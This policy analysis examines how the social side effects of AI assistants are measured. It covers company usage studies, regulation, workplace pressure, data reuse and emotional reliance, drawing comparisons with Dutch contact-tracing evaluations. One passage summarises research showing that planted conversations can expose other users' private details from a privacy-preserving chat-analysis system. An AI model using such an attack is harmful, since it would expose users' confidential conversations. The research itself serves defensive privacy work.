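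Anthropic has also applied the tool to politics. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations. In a plain random sample of 250,000, that share would be 25 conversations. Even a very large sample can therefore contain few examples of a rare effect, a difficulty the Dutch panel also had with warnings.

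Anthropic studies social side effects, and *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the team that does much of this work, describes the team's subject as Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another. But the company chooses which effects to study and when to publish. Its reports came out in January, March and June, and in mid-November its public dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

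### What outsiders can check

In a trial in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions about how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A laboratory at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, and one at Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude's coding tool saves. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May.

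Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the researchers' work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out details that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also shows where the company kept control. It chose research groups it already knew, paid for the computing, and had the final say on which results to share. In each study, it edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of conversations because they described how users got around its safeguards. It published the rest, so anyone can reanalyse the same totals.

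But nobody may read the conversations to check those totals, so it is hard to notice when a badly worded question has produced misleading groups. Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error.

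The wording of the question matters most in studies of harm. According to the appendix, if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always name one. If a researcher asks how each of 1,000 conversations shows the user's dependence on AI, the results could describe 1,000 dependent users, even if most of them only wanted a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. Researchers can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic also found that the descriptions sometimes make safety problems sound worse than they are.

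The trial covered only individual accounts, not business customers. A study of pressure at work with the same limit would have missed employees whose firms pay for Claude, who are the most likely to feel they have to use it.

To test privacy, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and they could not. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used their own copy of the system and invented medical conversations to show that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes expose private details from someone else's. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues replied that giving more researchers access also gives more people a reason to try. They chose Anthropic's system because it was the only one with strong privacy claims that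 was documented well enough to test, so other companies' systems may have the same weakness or a worse one.

### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI published what it called the largest study of ChatGPT's consumer use, *How people are using ChatGPT*. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the researchers analysed over a million conversations without reading any of them. Software removed personal information, and AI models then classified the messages. For some of the analysis, the researchers used a "data clean room", a secure system that accepted only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

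OpenAI now updates such figures regularly under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI reports on organisations separately. In October 2026, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) added downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which researchers can compare with other economic statistics.

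Signals mainly records uptake and work. It shows who uses ChatGPT, where and for which tasks, but not how using it affects people. OpenAI publishes figures for regions within a country only where its privacy thresholds allow, so the regions with the fewest users, where people may be excluded, are the most likely to be missing.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied one social side effect, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, more directly. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and carried out a four-week experiment with close to 1,000 people. Because they randomly assigned participants to different ways of using ChatGPT, they could separate the effects of each way from the habits of the people who choose it, which none of the contact-tracing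 evaluations had done. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the experiment could not compare users with non-users.

Outsiders can do less with OpenAI's data than they could in Anthropic's trial. They can download the totals and recombine them, but they cannot use the conversations to answer new questions.

### What developers report about their models

Most AI developers publish far less than these two about how their models are used, though they do publish reports when they release a model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how much these reports cover social matters. They collected 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties such as universities. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models.

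The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items as a check.

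Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Working conditions appeared in only 8 percent of developers' reports. Reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. The averages varied widely by developer:

| Developer | Average score (0 to 3) | Best-covered subject |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Bias; sensitive content |
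| Meta | 1.18 | Environmental costs |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Bias |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Sensitive content |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Unequal performance |

Part of the gap between developers and third parties comes from how the researchers selected sources. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a university paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored 0 on every subject it left out. The comparison therefore shows that outsiders who study a subject describe it thoroughly, but not that outsiders cover every model.

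The decline is harder to explain away, because the researchers could compare successive releases by the same developer. Asked about the reasons, one interviewee from a for-profit company said evaluations happen if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject. These are the views of a few people, but they fit the scores.

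The scores measure only how much detail a report gives, not whether the evaluation was sound. Reuel and colleagues also studied models apart from any particular use. They deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how people deploy a model. A developer could have scored 3 on every subject without examining uptake, exclusion, pressure or reuse of data, the four matters this reference follows.

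### Laws, public bodies and voluntary commitments

The company studies are voluntary. Several public arrangements also apply to AI in late 2026, but only some cover social side effects.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Are social side effects in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Yes | Only where they breach fundamental rights, for example through discrimination |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models, with a Code of Practice | Yes, though developers may comply without the Code | Manipulation is; the focus is safety and security |
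| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Some, such as persuasion; the focus is security |
| Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute | No | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Not in the steps announced so far |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how such a system performs throughout its life. Deployers must monitor the system too. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

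If a university ranks applicants with an AI system that systematically marks down disabled people, that could count as a serious incident, which the provider would have to report. Students losing the habit of writing because they use a chatbot for every essay would not be a reportable incident. The reporting duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as ranking applicants.

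Different rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how to comply and names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only manipulation is a social effect in the sense used here. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code also requires monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, assessment by independent outsiders.

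The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the Norwegian authority that stopped Smittestopp, it can force a company to act. How far it will use these powers to address social effects depends largely on how it interprets "society as a whole".

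The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to internal company data, which no AI company's trial offers. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request data for studying systemic risks from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company must supply the data unless it has specific grounds to ask for the request to be changed. Systemic risks under the act include effects on elections, children and people's mental well-being. An AI assistant is covered only if the Commission designates it, or a part of it such as its search function, as a very large platform or search engine.

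In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to order changes. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Reuel and colleagues left the institute's joint evaluations with developers out of their data because these concerned subjects such as biological weapons. But the institute does study some social effects, including how AI persuades people and how people use chatbots for emotional support.

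In the United States, NIST published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI in 2024. The risks it lists include bias, excessive reliance on AI systems and emotional attachment to them, and it recommends monitoring after release. Companies do not have to follow it. NIST's own centre for testing AI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so unless the standards require a procedure for studying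 social effects, the auditors will have no reason to ask about those effects.

### Incident databases

Information on impacts and incidents is the least developed of the three kinds. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from anyone and relies on published reports, mostly news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents. Both cover social harms as well as accidents. Stein and colleagues noted that such databases have already helped researchers classify and count harms from AI.

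The incident databases rely mainly on published reports, so they can record a wrongful arrest or a leak of private conversations soon after a newspaper reports it. They cannot show how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported or how many people used the system without harm. They also tend to miss problems that seldom make the news, such as a manager insisting that an employee use an AI tool. The little-used Dutch reporting line could at least have passed that employee's complaint to an inspectorate, whereas nobody is obliged to investigate or reply to an entry in an incident database.

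## Have the same side effects appeared with AI?

All four issues monitored with contact-tracing apps have also arisen with AI. Researchers have measured uptake well, exclusion fairly well and pressure at work poorly. Most of what we know about reused data comes from courts, journalists and company announcements. Some people have also come to rely emotionally on AI chatbots, an effect the apps could not have had.

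### Uptake: far more code, slightly more software

In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, according to a representative survey of 5,119 adults in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The US Census Bureau's figure eight months earlier was 57 percent, but the Bureau had asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. In August 2026, 32 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

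Counts of workers who use AI also differ from counts of organisations that have adopted it. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025. In the seven EU countries, 65 percent of respondents used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, so the 65 percent is probably too high, but a government that surveyed only employers would still miss much of the use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of firms using AI and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 country-industry combinations. The two results are compatible, because the counts can rise and fall together even if one is always three times the other.

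Programmers offer the best chance to compare use with benefit, because GitHub, where many of them store their code, records each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Apparent non-adopters from the same year would have been an unreliable comparison, because many were probably using AI privately.

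The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a line of code, agents that work beside the programmer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

| Stage of work | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
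| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes. The researchers estimated it at 0.25. If writing and reviewing code matter equally, the standard formula at that elasticity gives 21 percent more output when programmers write twice as much code but review no more than before. Even unlimited code would add only 26 percent.

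Users gained even less. The number of new apps grew in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of the apps had hardly any users. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the researchers could not tell which. They also could not see software that companies build for their own staff, which may have improved more.

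In this comparison, anything else that changed for programmers within a year could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, the study ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and compared its estimate for the earliest tool with the result of a randomised experiment.

In medicine, AI "scribes" listen to a patient's visit and draft the notes. Becker's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Adopters benefited, but only a little for a tool that does much of the typing. They spent 16 fewer minutes on notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system as a whole. They saw about one more patient every two weeks, and the time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly.

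The broadest evidence on pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, such as accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. It used answers from 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited, which the national statistics office linked to official records of earnings and hours. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. It found no average effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out a change of more than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and reported large productivity gains. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. The records end in December 2024, before most people had agents that could complete whole tasks, so the findings may not apply to the tools of 2026.

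The people who use AI most don't always benefit most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. The less experienced programmers used AI most, but only the experienced ones became more productive.

These studies could measure benefit because employers, GitHub and governments already kept records of work that researchers could link to AI use. The Dutch evaluators had no such records. But the most common use of chatbots is searching for information, which 42 percent of American adults use them for, and these searches leave no output to count. Nobody has measured how much better informed those people are, or how often a chatbot misled them.

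### Exclusion: age, income and the paid version

Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use fell with age and rose with income. Among Americans under 30, 66 percent used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 or over. Among people in lower-income families, 41 percent used them, compared with 66 percent in upper-income families.

As with CoronaMelder, most non-users did not say they were unable to use the technology. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason for not using it, and fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. But only 6 percent of people aged 65 or over felt very confident about using a chatbot, and someone who has never been shown what a chatbot can do may say they are not interested, so asking people for their reasons cannot fully separate lack of interest from unfamiliarity.

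Income also affects which chatbot people use. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 adults in March and April 2026, recruiting them by postal address rather than online. The survey listed a chatbot that does not exist, "Clarity AI", and they removed the 43 answers from people who claimed to use it.

| Weekly users of | In households earning $100,000 or more | In households earning under $50,000 |
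|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 17% |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 20% |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32% |
| All US adults | 50% | 24% |

Only 201 respondents used Claude, but even at the lower end of the margin of error, 75 percent of them were in the top group. This matters for monitoring because Anthropic has published the most detailed studies of what people do with a chatbot, and its conversations come disproportionately from well-off people. There is no comparable public record for Meta's users, who are closest to the poorer half of the country.

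Few people pay for the better versions. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports, citing PNC Bank data, that about 2 percent of American households paid for generative AI, many of them with high incomes. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who had used AI for work in the past week how they got it. A third used a service their employer provided, half used their own subscription or a free version, and 11 percent used both kinds. So the quality of the AI people use at work can depend on what they or their employers can afford.

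Differences between countries are also large. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14 percent in the rest of the world, and that the gap had widened during 2025. Microsoft's estimates start from its own product data, so they depend on assumptions about people who use other products. Esnaashari and colleagues found the opposite pattern among public employees, with 84 percent of South Africans using generative AI and 55 percent of Britons. But 52 percent of the South Africans in their sample were under 30, compared with 12 percent of the Britons, and the researchers did not weight the answers to correct for this.

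Surveys of randomly chosen people produced nearly all the reliable evidence here, since providers' data cover only users. The largest gap in the surveys is language. Esnaashari and colleagues ran theirs only in English, even in Poland and Spain, and the American figures for Asian adults cover only those who speak English. Someone whose chatbot works badly in their own language is therefore likely to be missing from both the providers' data and the surveys. The surveys also don't show whether people without AI are losing anything as a result, such as a job or a place on a course.

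### Pressure at work, in both directions

In October 2024, 12 percent of American employees said that their employer encouraged the use of chatbots, 8 percent said that it discouraged their use, and half said that it did neither, according to Pew Research Center's *Workers' experience with AI chatbots in their jobs* (2025). These figures are old for such a fast-moving subject, but more recent ones come mainly from commercial polls, whose samples are harder to judge. Two of these polls, one in Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* and one by Omni Calculator, also measured both encouragement and discouragement.

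| Poll | Towards AI | Away from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2024 | 12% encouraged | 8% discouraged |
| Founder Reports, 2026 (2,078 workers) | 6% required to use it | 2% prohibited from using it |
| Omni Calculator, 2026 (918 workers) | 22% expected to use official tools | 5% blocked from using it |

Other polls gave different results, depending on whom they asked and how. In Business' *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations* reports a February 2026 poll of 1,250 people in corporate computer jobs, in which 21 percent said that AI use was required, more than three times the Founder Reports figure. HR Dive reported a poll by the staffing company Howdy.com in which 75 percent of workers said that their employer expected them to use AI, officially or unofficially, but only one in five felt pressured to use it in situations they were unsure about.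 In a 2026 report by ETS, an American testing organisation, 60 percent of workers felt pressure to adopt AI before they were ready.

All three polls in the table measured employers' policies, and the ETS and Howdy.com figures on how people felt cover only pressure to use AI. None of these polls asked, as the Dutch panel did, who was obliging people. We therefore don't know how many workers feel obliged to use AI because of a manager, how many because of their own ambition, and how many feel they must hide their use of it.

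The best evidence on compulsion comes from a Chinese medical device maker. In March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an internal AI assistant, but only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target, and repeated misses cost them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text and time of every query for *When Less Is More*.

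The order did get people to start using the assistant, and 31.2 percent of employees used it for the first time in April. But 12 percent of that period's users sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Many queries came just before the end of the month. Gong and colleagues counted exact repeats and used an AI model to sort queries by their relevance to work, after checking the model against human judges on 1,000 examples. They found that 31 percent of queries were repeated, personal or otherwise off-task.

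In July the company halved the target because staff had complained that it took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once and 15 were still enforcing the old target of 200 queries in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 29 per person per month, or 30 percent. About 90 percent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task, and the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see.

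Branches were not randomly assigned to switch early, so the early ones may have been better run. But sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch, which makes this less likely. The study covers one company and compares a high target with a lower one, so it does not show how staff would have done with no target. It does show that compulsion can make a measure of uptake misleading, since anyone counting queries in spring 2025 would have concluded that the assistant was a great success.

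Most employers use milder methods. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40 percent of workers had used one for work, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. Where the employer encouraged use and supplied chatbots and training, 93 percent had. Some of those workers probably welcomed the encouragement and others probably took it as an instruction, but we can't tell from the figures how many did each. Pressure can also come through workload. In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 29 percent said that AI had increased what was expected of them at work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that most of the artists it surveyed strongly disliked generative AI, and that those who had used it had often felt pressured by an employer or client.

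Employers who forbid AI have not stopped their staff from using it. In a 2026 survey of 1,250 office workers at large firms, commissioned by the software company PagerDuty, 66 percent said they had used AI tools at work that they believed their employer did not permit. PagerDuty sells tools to IT departments and benefits when they worry about unapproved AI use, and the survey question counted people who had done this once along with those who did it daily. The finding still fits the Ipsos data, in which half of the people who used AI for work did so without a service from their employer.

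A ban on generative AI can be hardest on people who depend on it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with software professionals who are blind or have low vision. Of the eight whose companies prohibited generative AI, five admitted using it secretly, some on a personal laptop. They worried that without it they would work more slowly than their colleagues and could lose their jobs as a result.

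Workers also hide that they are not using AI. In the Howdy.com poll, one in six said they sometimes pretended to use it, and 26 percent of Omni Calculator's respondents avoided or refused it without telling their manager. An employer who relies on what staff report openly will therefore be wrong about both the workers who hide their AI use and those who hide that they don't use it.

The one rigorous study here was possible only because a company shared its staff's queries, and the rest of the evidence comes from opinion polls and interviews. These sources contain almost nothing about performance reviews. Gong and colleagues note that firms increasingly count AI use in reviews, but we do not know how many firms do so, or how many people have lost a bonus or a promotion as a result.

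### Data reuse: courts, police and advertisers

The medical-device company's logs also show how easily records can be put to new uses. The company had introduced the assistant to help staff find technical documents and customer records. Within months, employees were being fined based on how many queries they made, and the researchers could link the text of each employee's queries to personnel files and sales figures. The researchers published no individual's details, but someone less scrupulous could learn a great deal about a person from the same logs.

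A promise to ChatGPT users about their data gave way to a legal power, as the one about TraceTogether had. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted conversations within 30 days, except where the law required it to keep them. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York made that exception apply to almost all users. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence for a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI told its users in early June, about three weeks later. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September, but in November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

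Police requests are harder to see. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant that asked OpenAI to identify a user by what he had typed. During an investigation of a child abuse network, the suspect had told an undercover officer about two of his prompts, both harmless. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to comply with such orders, so the company broke no promise. The public learned of the request because a court unsealed the warrant.

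OpenAI also passes on some information without being asked. In August 2025 it said that staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat. It said it did not report users at risk of harming themselves, to protect their privacy. Singapore's government made a similar case for police use of tracing data. The case for OpenAI's policy is stronger because its reviewers act on a threat they have read. But people who confide in a chatbot may not expect anyone to read what they write.

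AI companies have been most open about reusing conversations for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT, matched to the subject of the conversation, and promised that advertisers would not see the conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a last resort in 2024.

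People seem to expect such side effects. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about seven in ten Americans thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and most non-users gave privacy as a reason for not using it.

All these cases became known through court files, a journalist or the company's own announcement. No survey or usage study would have found them. Companies publish counts of government requests, but these do not show what the police did with the data or whether it helped. Records held by employers are even less visible, since an employee seldom learns who has read their queries.

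### Emotional reliance: an effect outside the list

People did not confide in contact-tracing apps, so none of the four matters covers what happens when people grow attached to a product. Ten percent of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and a smaller share use them for company, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among adults under 30, it is one in five. Most people said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness or relationships.

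OpenAI has tried to estimate how many people depend on ChatGPT emotionally, rather than just use it for support. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined attachment and on software that sorts conversations. Because such attachment is rare, even small errors matter. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15 percent could be false alarms.

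The four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to showing causes. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But participants chose how long they talked, and the random assignment did not cover this, so it remains open whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people talk to them longer. A study would have to assign the amount of use to settle this.

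The most striking evidence came from users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The company restored the model for paying customers within days, and Altman admitted that it had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people.

This evidence comes from surveys, classifiers and one short experiment. None of them covers the long term, so nobody yet knows how years of daily conversation with a chatbot affect a person's friendships. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only adults, so their figures do not cover teenagers. The Dutch evaluators could draw up a reasonable list of side effects before launch because CoronaMelder did only one thing. People keep finding new uses for chatbots, and a questionnaire based on contact-tracing apps would not have included a question about friendship.

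## How could the social side effects of AI be monitored?

The CoronaMelder questionnaire would miss many of AI's social effects, such as those on friendship. AI assistants differ from a contact-tracing app in what they are for, who owns them, how they reach people, how long they will last, and how many people they leave unaffected. Each difference rules out part of the Dutch evaluators' method, but some of it still applies.

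### Where the comparison breaks down

CoronaMelder had one purpose, so a small team could list its likely side effects before the national release. People use an AI assistant for many purposes, such as writing code, drafting complaints and talking about a divorce. Ziosi and colleagues observed that anyone managing the risks of such systems has to look beyond the intended uses, and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses. It still makes sense to list likely side effects before measuring anything, but a monitor of AI would need a separate list for each setting, such as work, school or health care, and would have to keep revising them. Van der Laan and colleagues did this in a small way in their Dutch panel study, changing some questions between rounds to follow the news, for instance about misconceptions. They could have added a question about employers who wanted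 the app switched off in the same way.

The Dutch state also owned its app. It could count active copies on its own server, have the health services ask people why they wanted a test, and switch the app off. No government can do this with ChatGPT or Claude. Surveys, interviews and reporting lines work the same way for AI because they need no company's permission. Getting usage data from a private provider requires either the provider's goodwill or a law that compels it to share the data.

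Dutch survey respondents could say whether they had used the contact-tracing app CoronaMelder, but an office worker may use AI in a word processor, an e-mail program, a customer database and a phone without knowing which company's model is behind any of them. A questionnaire should therefore ask people what happened to them before asking which product was involved.

Providers may object that nobody can attribute an effect to any one of them. This hardly matters for pressure at work, which comes from the employer, but it matters more for emotional reliance. Suppose one assistant has 40 percent of all users but 70 percent of those who say they could not do without a chatbot. This would justify a closer look at that assistant, although its provider could fairly reply that lonely people were more likely to choose it in the first place.

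The law behind CoronaMelder lapsed every three months unless the government renewed it. ChatGPT as a whole is unlikely to face such a rule, but organisations could set expiry dates on their own decisions about AI, such as a ministry's contract for an assistant, a school's permission to use one, or an employer's requirement that staff use one. Anyone who wanted to continue would then have to look at the evidence and give reasons, as the Dutch minister did.

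The Dutch evaluators could compare users with non-users because most people never ran the app. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in early 2026, but they tended to be older and poorer than users, and AI can still affect them, for example when an employer's software ranks their job applications. Comparing heavier with lighter use, or earlier with later adoption, is more promising. The Chinese medical device company that enforced two different monthly targets at once accidentally allowed such a comparison. An employer could arrange one by introducing a tool to departments in random order.

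### Eight steps and their record

A monitoring system for AI could have eight steps. Contact-tracing apps provide some experience with most of them, though not always encouraging experience.

| Step | Tried with the apps | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Name the effects and their opposites | Dutch evaluators listed unintended effects before the national release | Listing the opposites |
| Take a baseline | The Netherlands compared demand for tests in pilot regions and elsewhere | A baseline for pressure |
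| Survey the same people repeatedly | Dutch panel, four rounds in five months | A panel large enough for small groups |
| Obtain usage totals | Server counts in the Netherlands; anonymous daily packets in England and Wales | Obliging AI providers to supply totals on social effects |
| Open a reporting line | Dutch line, with one possible case in eight weeks | Analysing reports together to find patterns |
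| Set thresholds | Nobody set a number; Dutch law forced a regular decision | A number that obliges a named official to respond |
| Publish on a schedule | Weekly Dutch counts; six-monthly Australian reports | Researchers reporting to parliament themselves |
| Limit reuse | Laws protected the apps' data | A specific law for survey answers and reports |

Pressure at work can push people to use AI or to avoid it. It is a good case to follow through these steps because the Dutch law and the Dutch panel both covered only one of these directions. A manager at an insurance company, for example, might require claims handlers to make 200 AI queries a month and cut the bonus of anyone who falls short. A nurse whose hospital forbids chatbots might secretly use one on her own phone to draft handover notes.

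### Naming the effects and their opposites

Pressure to use CoronaMelder was easy to foresee. When the Dutch upper house examined the bill, members of the governing party VVD warned that social pressure could arise despite the ban on compulsion, even though nobody could check who used the app (Eerste Kamer). Such pressure did arise, but they had not mentioned the opposite pressure, not to use the app. The three forms of misuse that VNG (2020) later described to municipalities did not include it either. An easy way to avoid such gaps is to ask what the reverse of each feared effect would look like.

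| Matter | Feared effect | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | People who would benefit do not use AI | People use it heavily and gain little |
| Exclusion | People cannot get AI or operate it | People cannot avoid it, because the human alternative has gone |
| Pressure | An employer demands its use | An employer forbids it, or staff hide that they use it |
| Data reuse | Others obtain conversations that people thought were private | A company deletes or withholds records that could prove harm |
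| Emotional reliance | People come to depend on a chatbot | The company withdraws a chatbot on which people depend |

To measure pressure, the monitor could ask every worker whether anyone at work had required, encouraged, discouraged or forbidden the use of AI in the past three months, with "none of these" as an option. It could then ask what would have happened if the person had not gone along. The claims handler would answer "required" and mention the bonus, while the nurse would answer "forbidden" and mention a formal warning. The Dutch panel asked about sources only if people felt obliged, so it would have missed the nurse.

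An employer may require a tool, as most do with e-mail, and a hospital may ban chatbots to protect its patients. The monitor's task is to find out how common such rules are and how they affect people. Asking what happens to people who don't comply helps to distinguish a manager's encouragement from a fine, and makes it harder for an employer to disguise a requirement as advice.

No list of side effects will be complete, so the monitor should also interview a few dozen workers before each survey round and end the questionnaire with an open question. The Dutch interviews about the contact-tracing app revealed that users' keys were being processed late, a problem that the staff questionnaires had not shown.

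### Taking a baseline

Van der Laan and colleagues drew their first sample from panel members who had also answered a health questionnaire in late 2019 and one about the coronavirus in March 2020, so they had information about the same people from before the app, some of it from before the pandemic. They could not have asked earlier whether people felt obliged to use the app, because it did not exist yet.

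It is too late to take a baseline from before chatbots, but there are partial substitutes. Statistics offices hold records of earnings and hours going back many years, which the Danish study of chatbots and pay used. A monitor can also take a new baseline before a particular change. If the insurer announces in October that AI use will count towards bonuses from January, a survey in November will show how staff worked and felt before the change.

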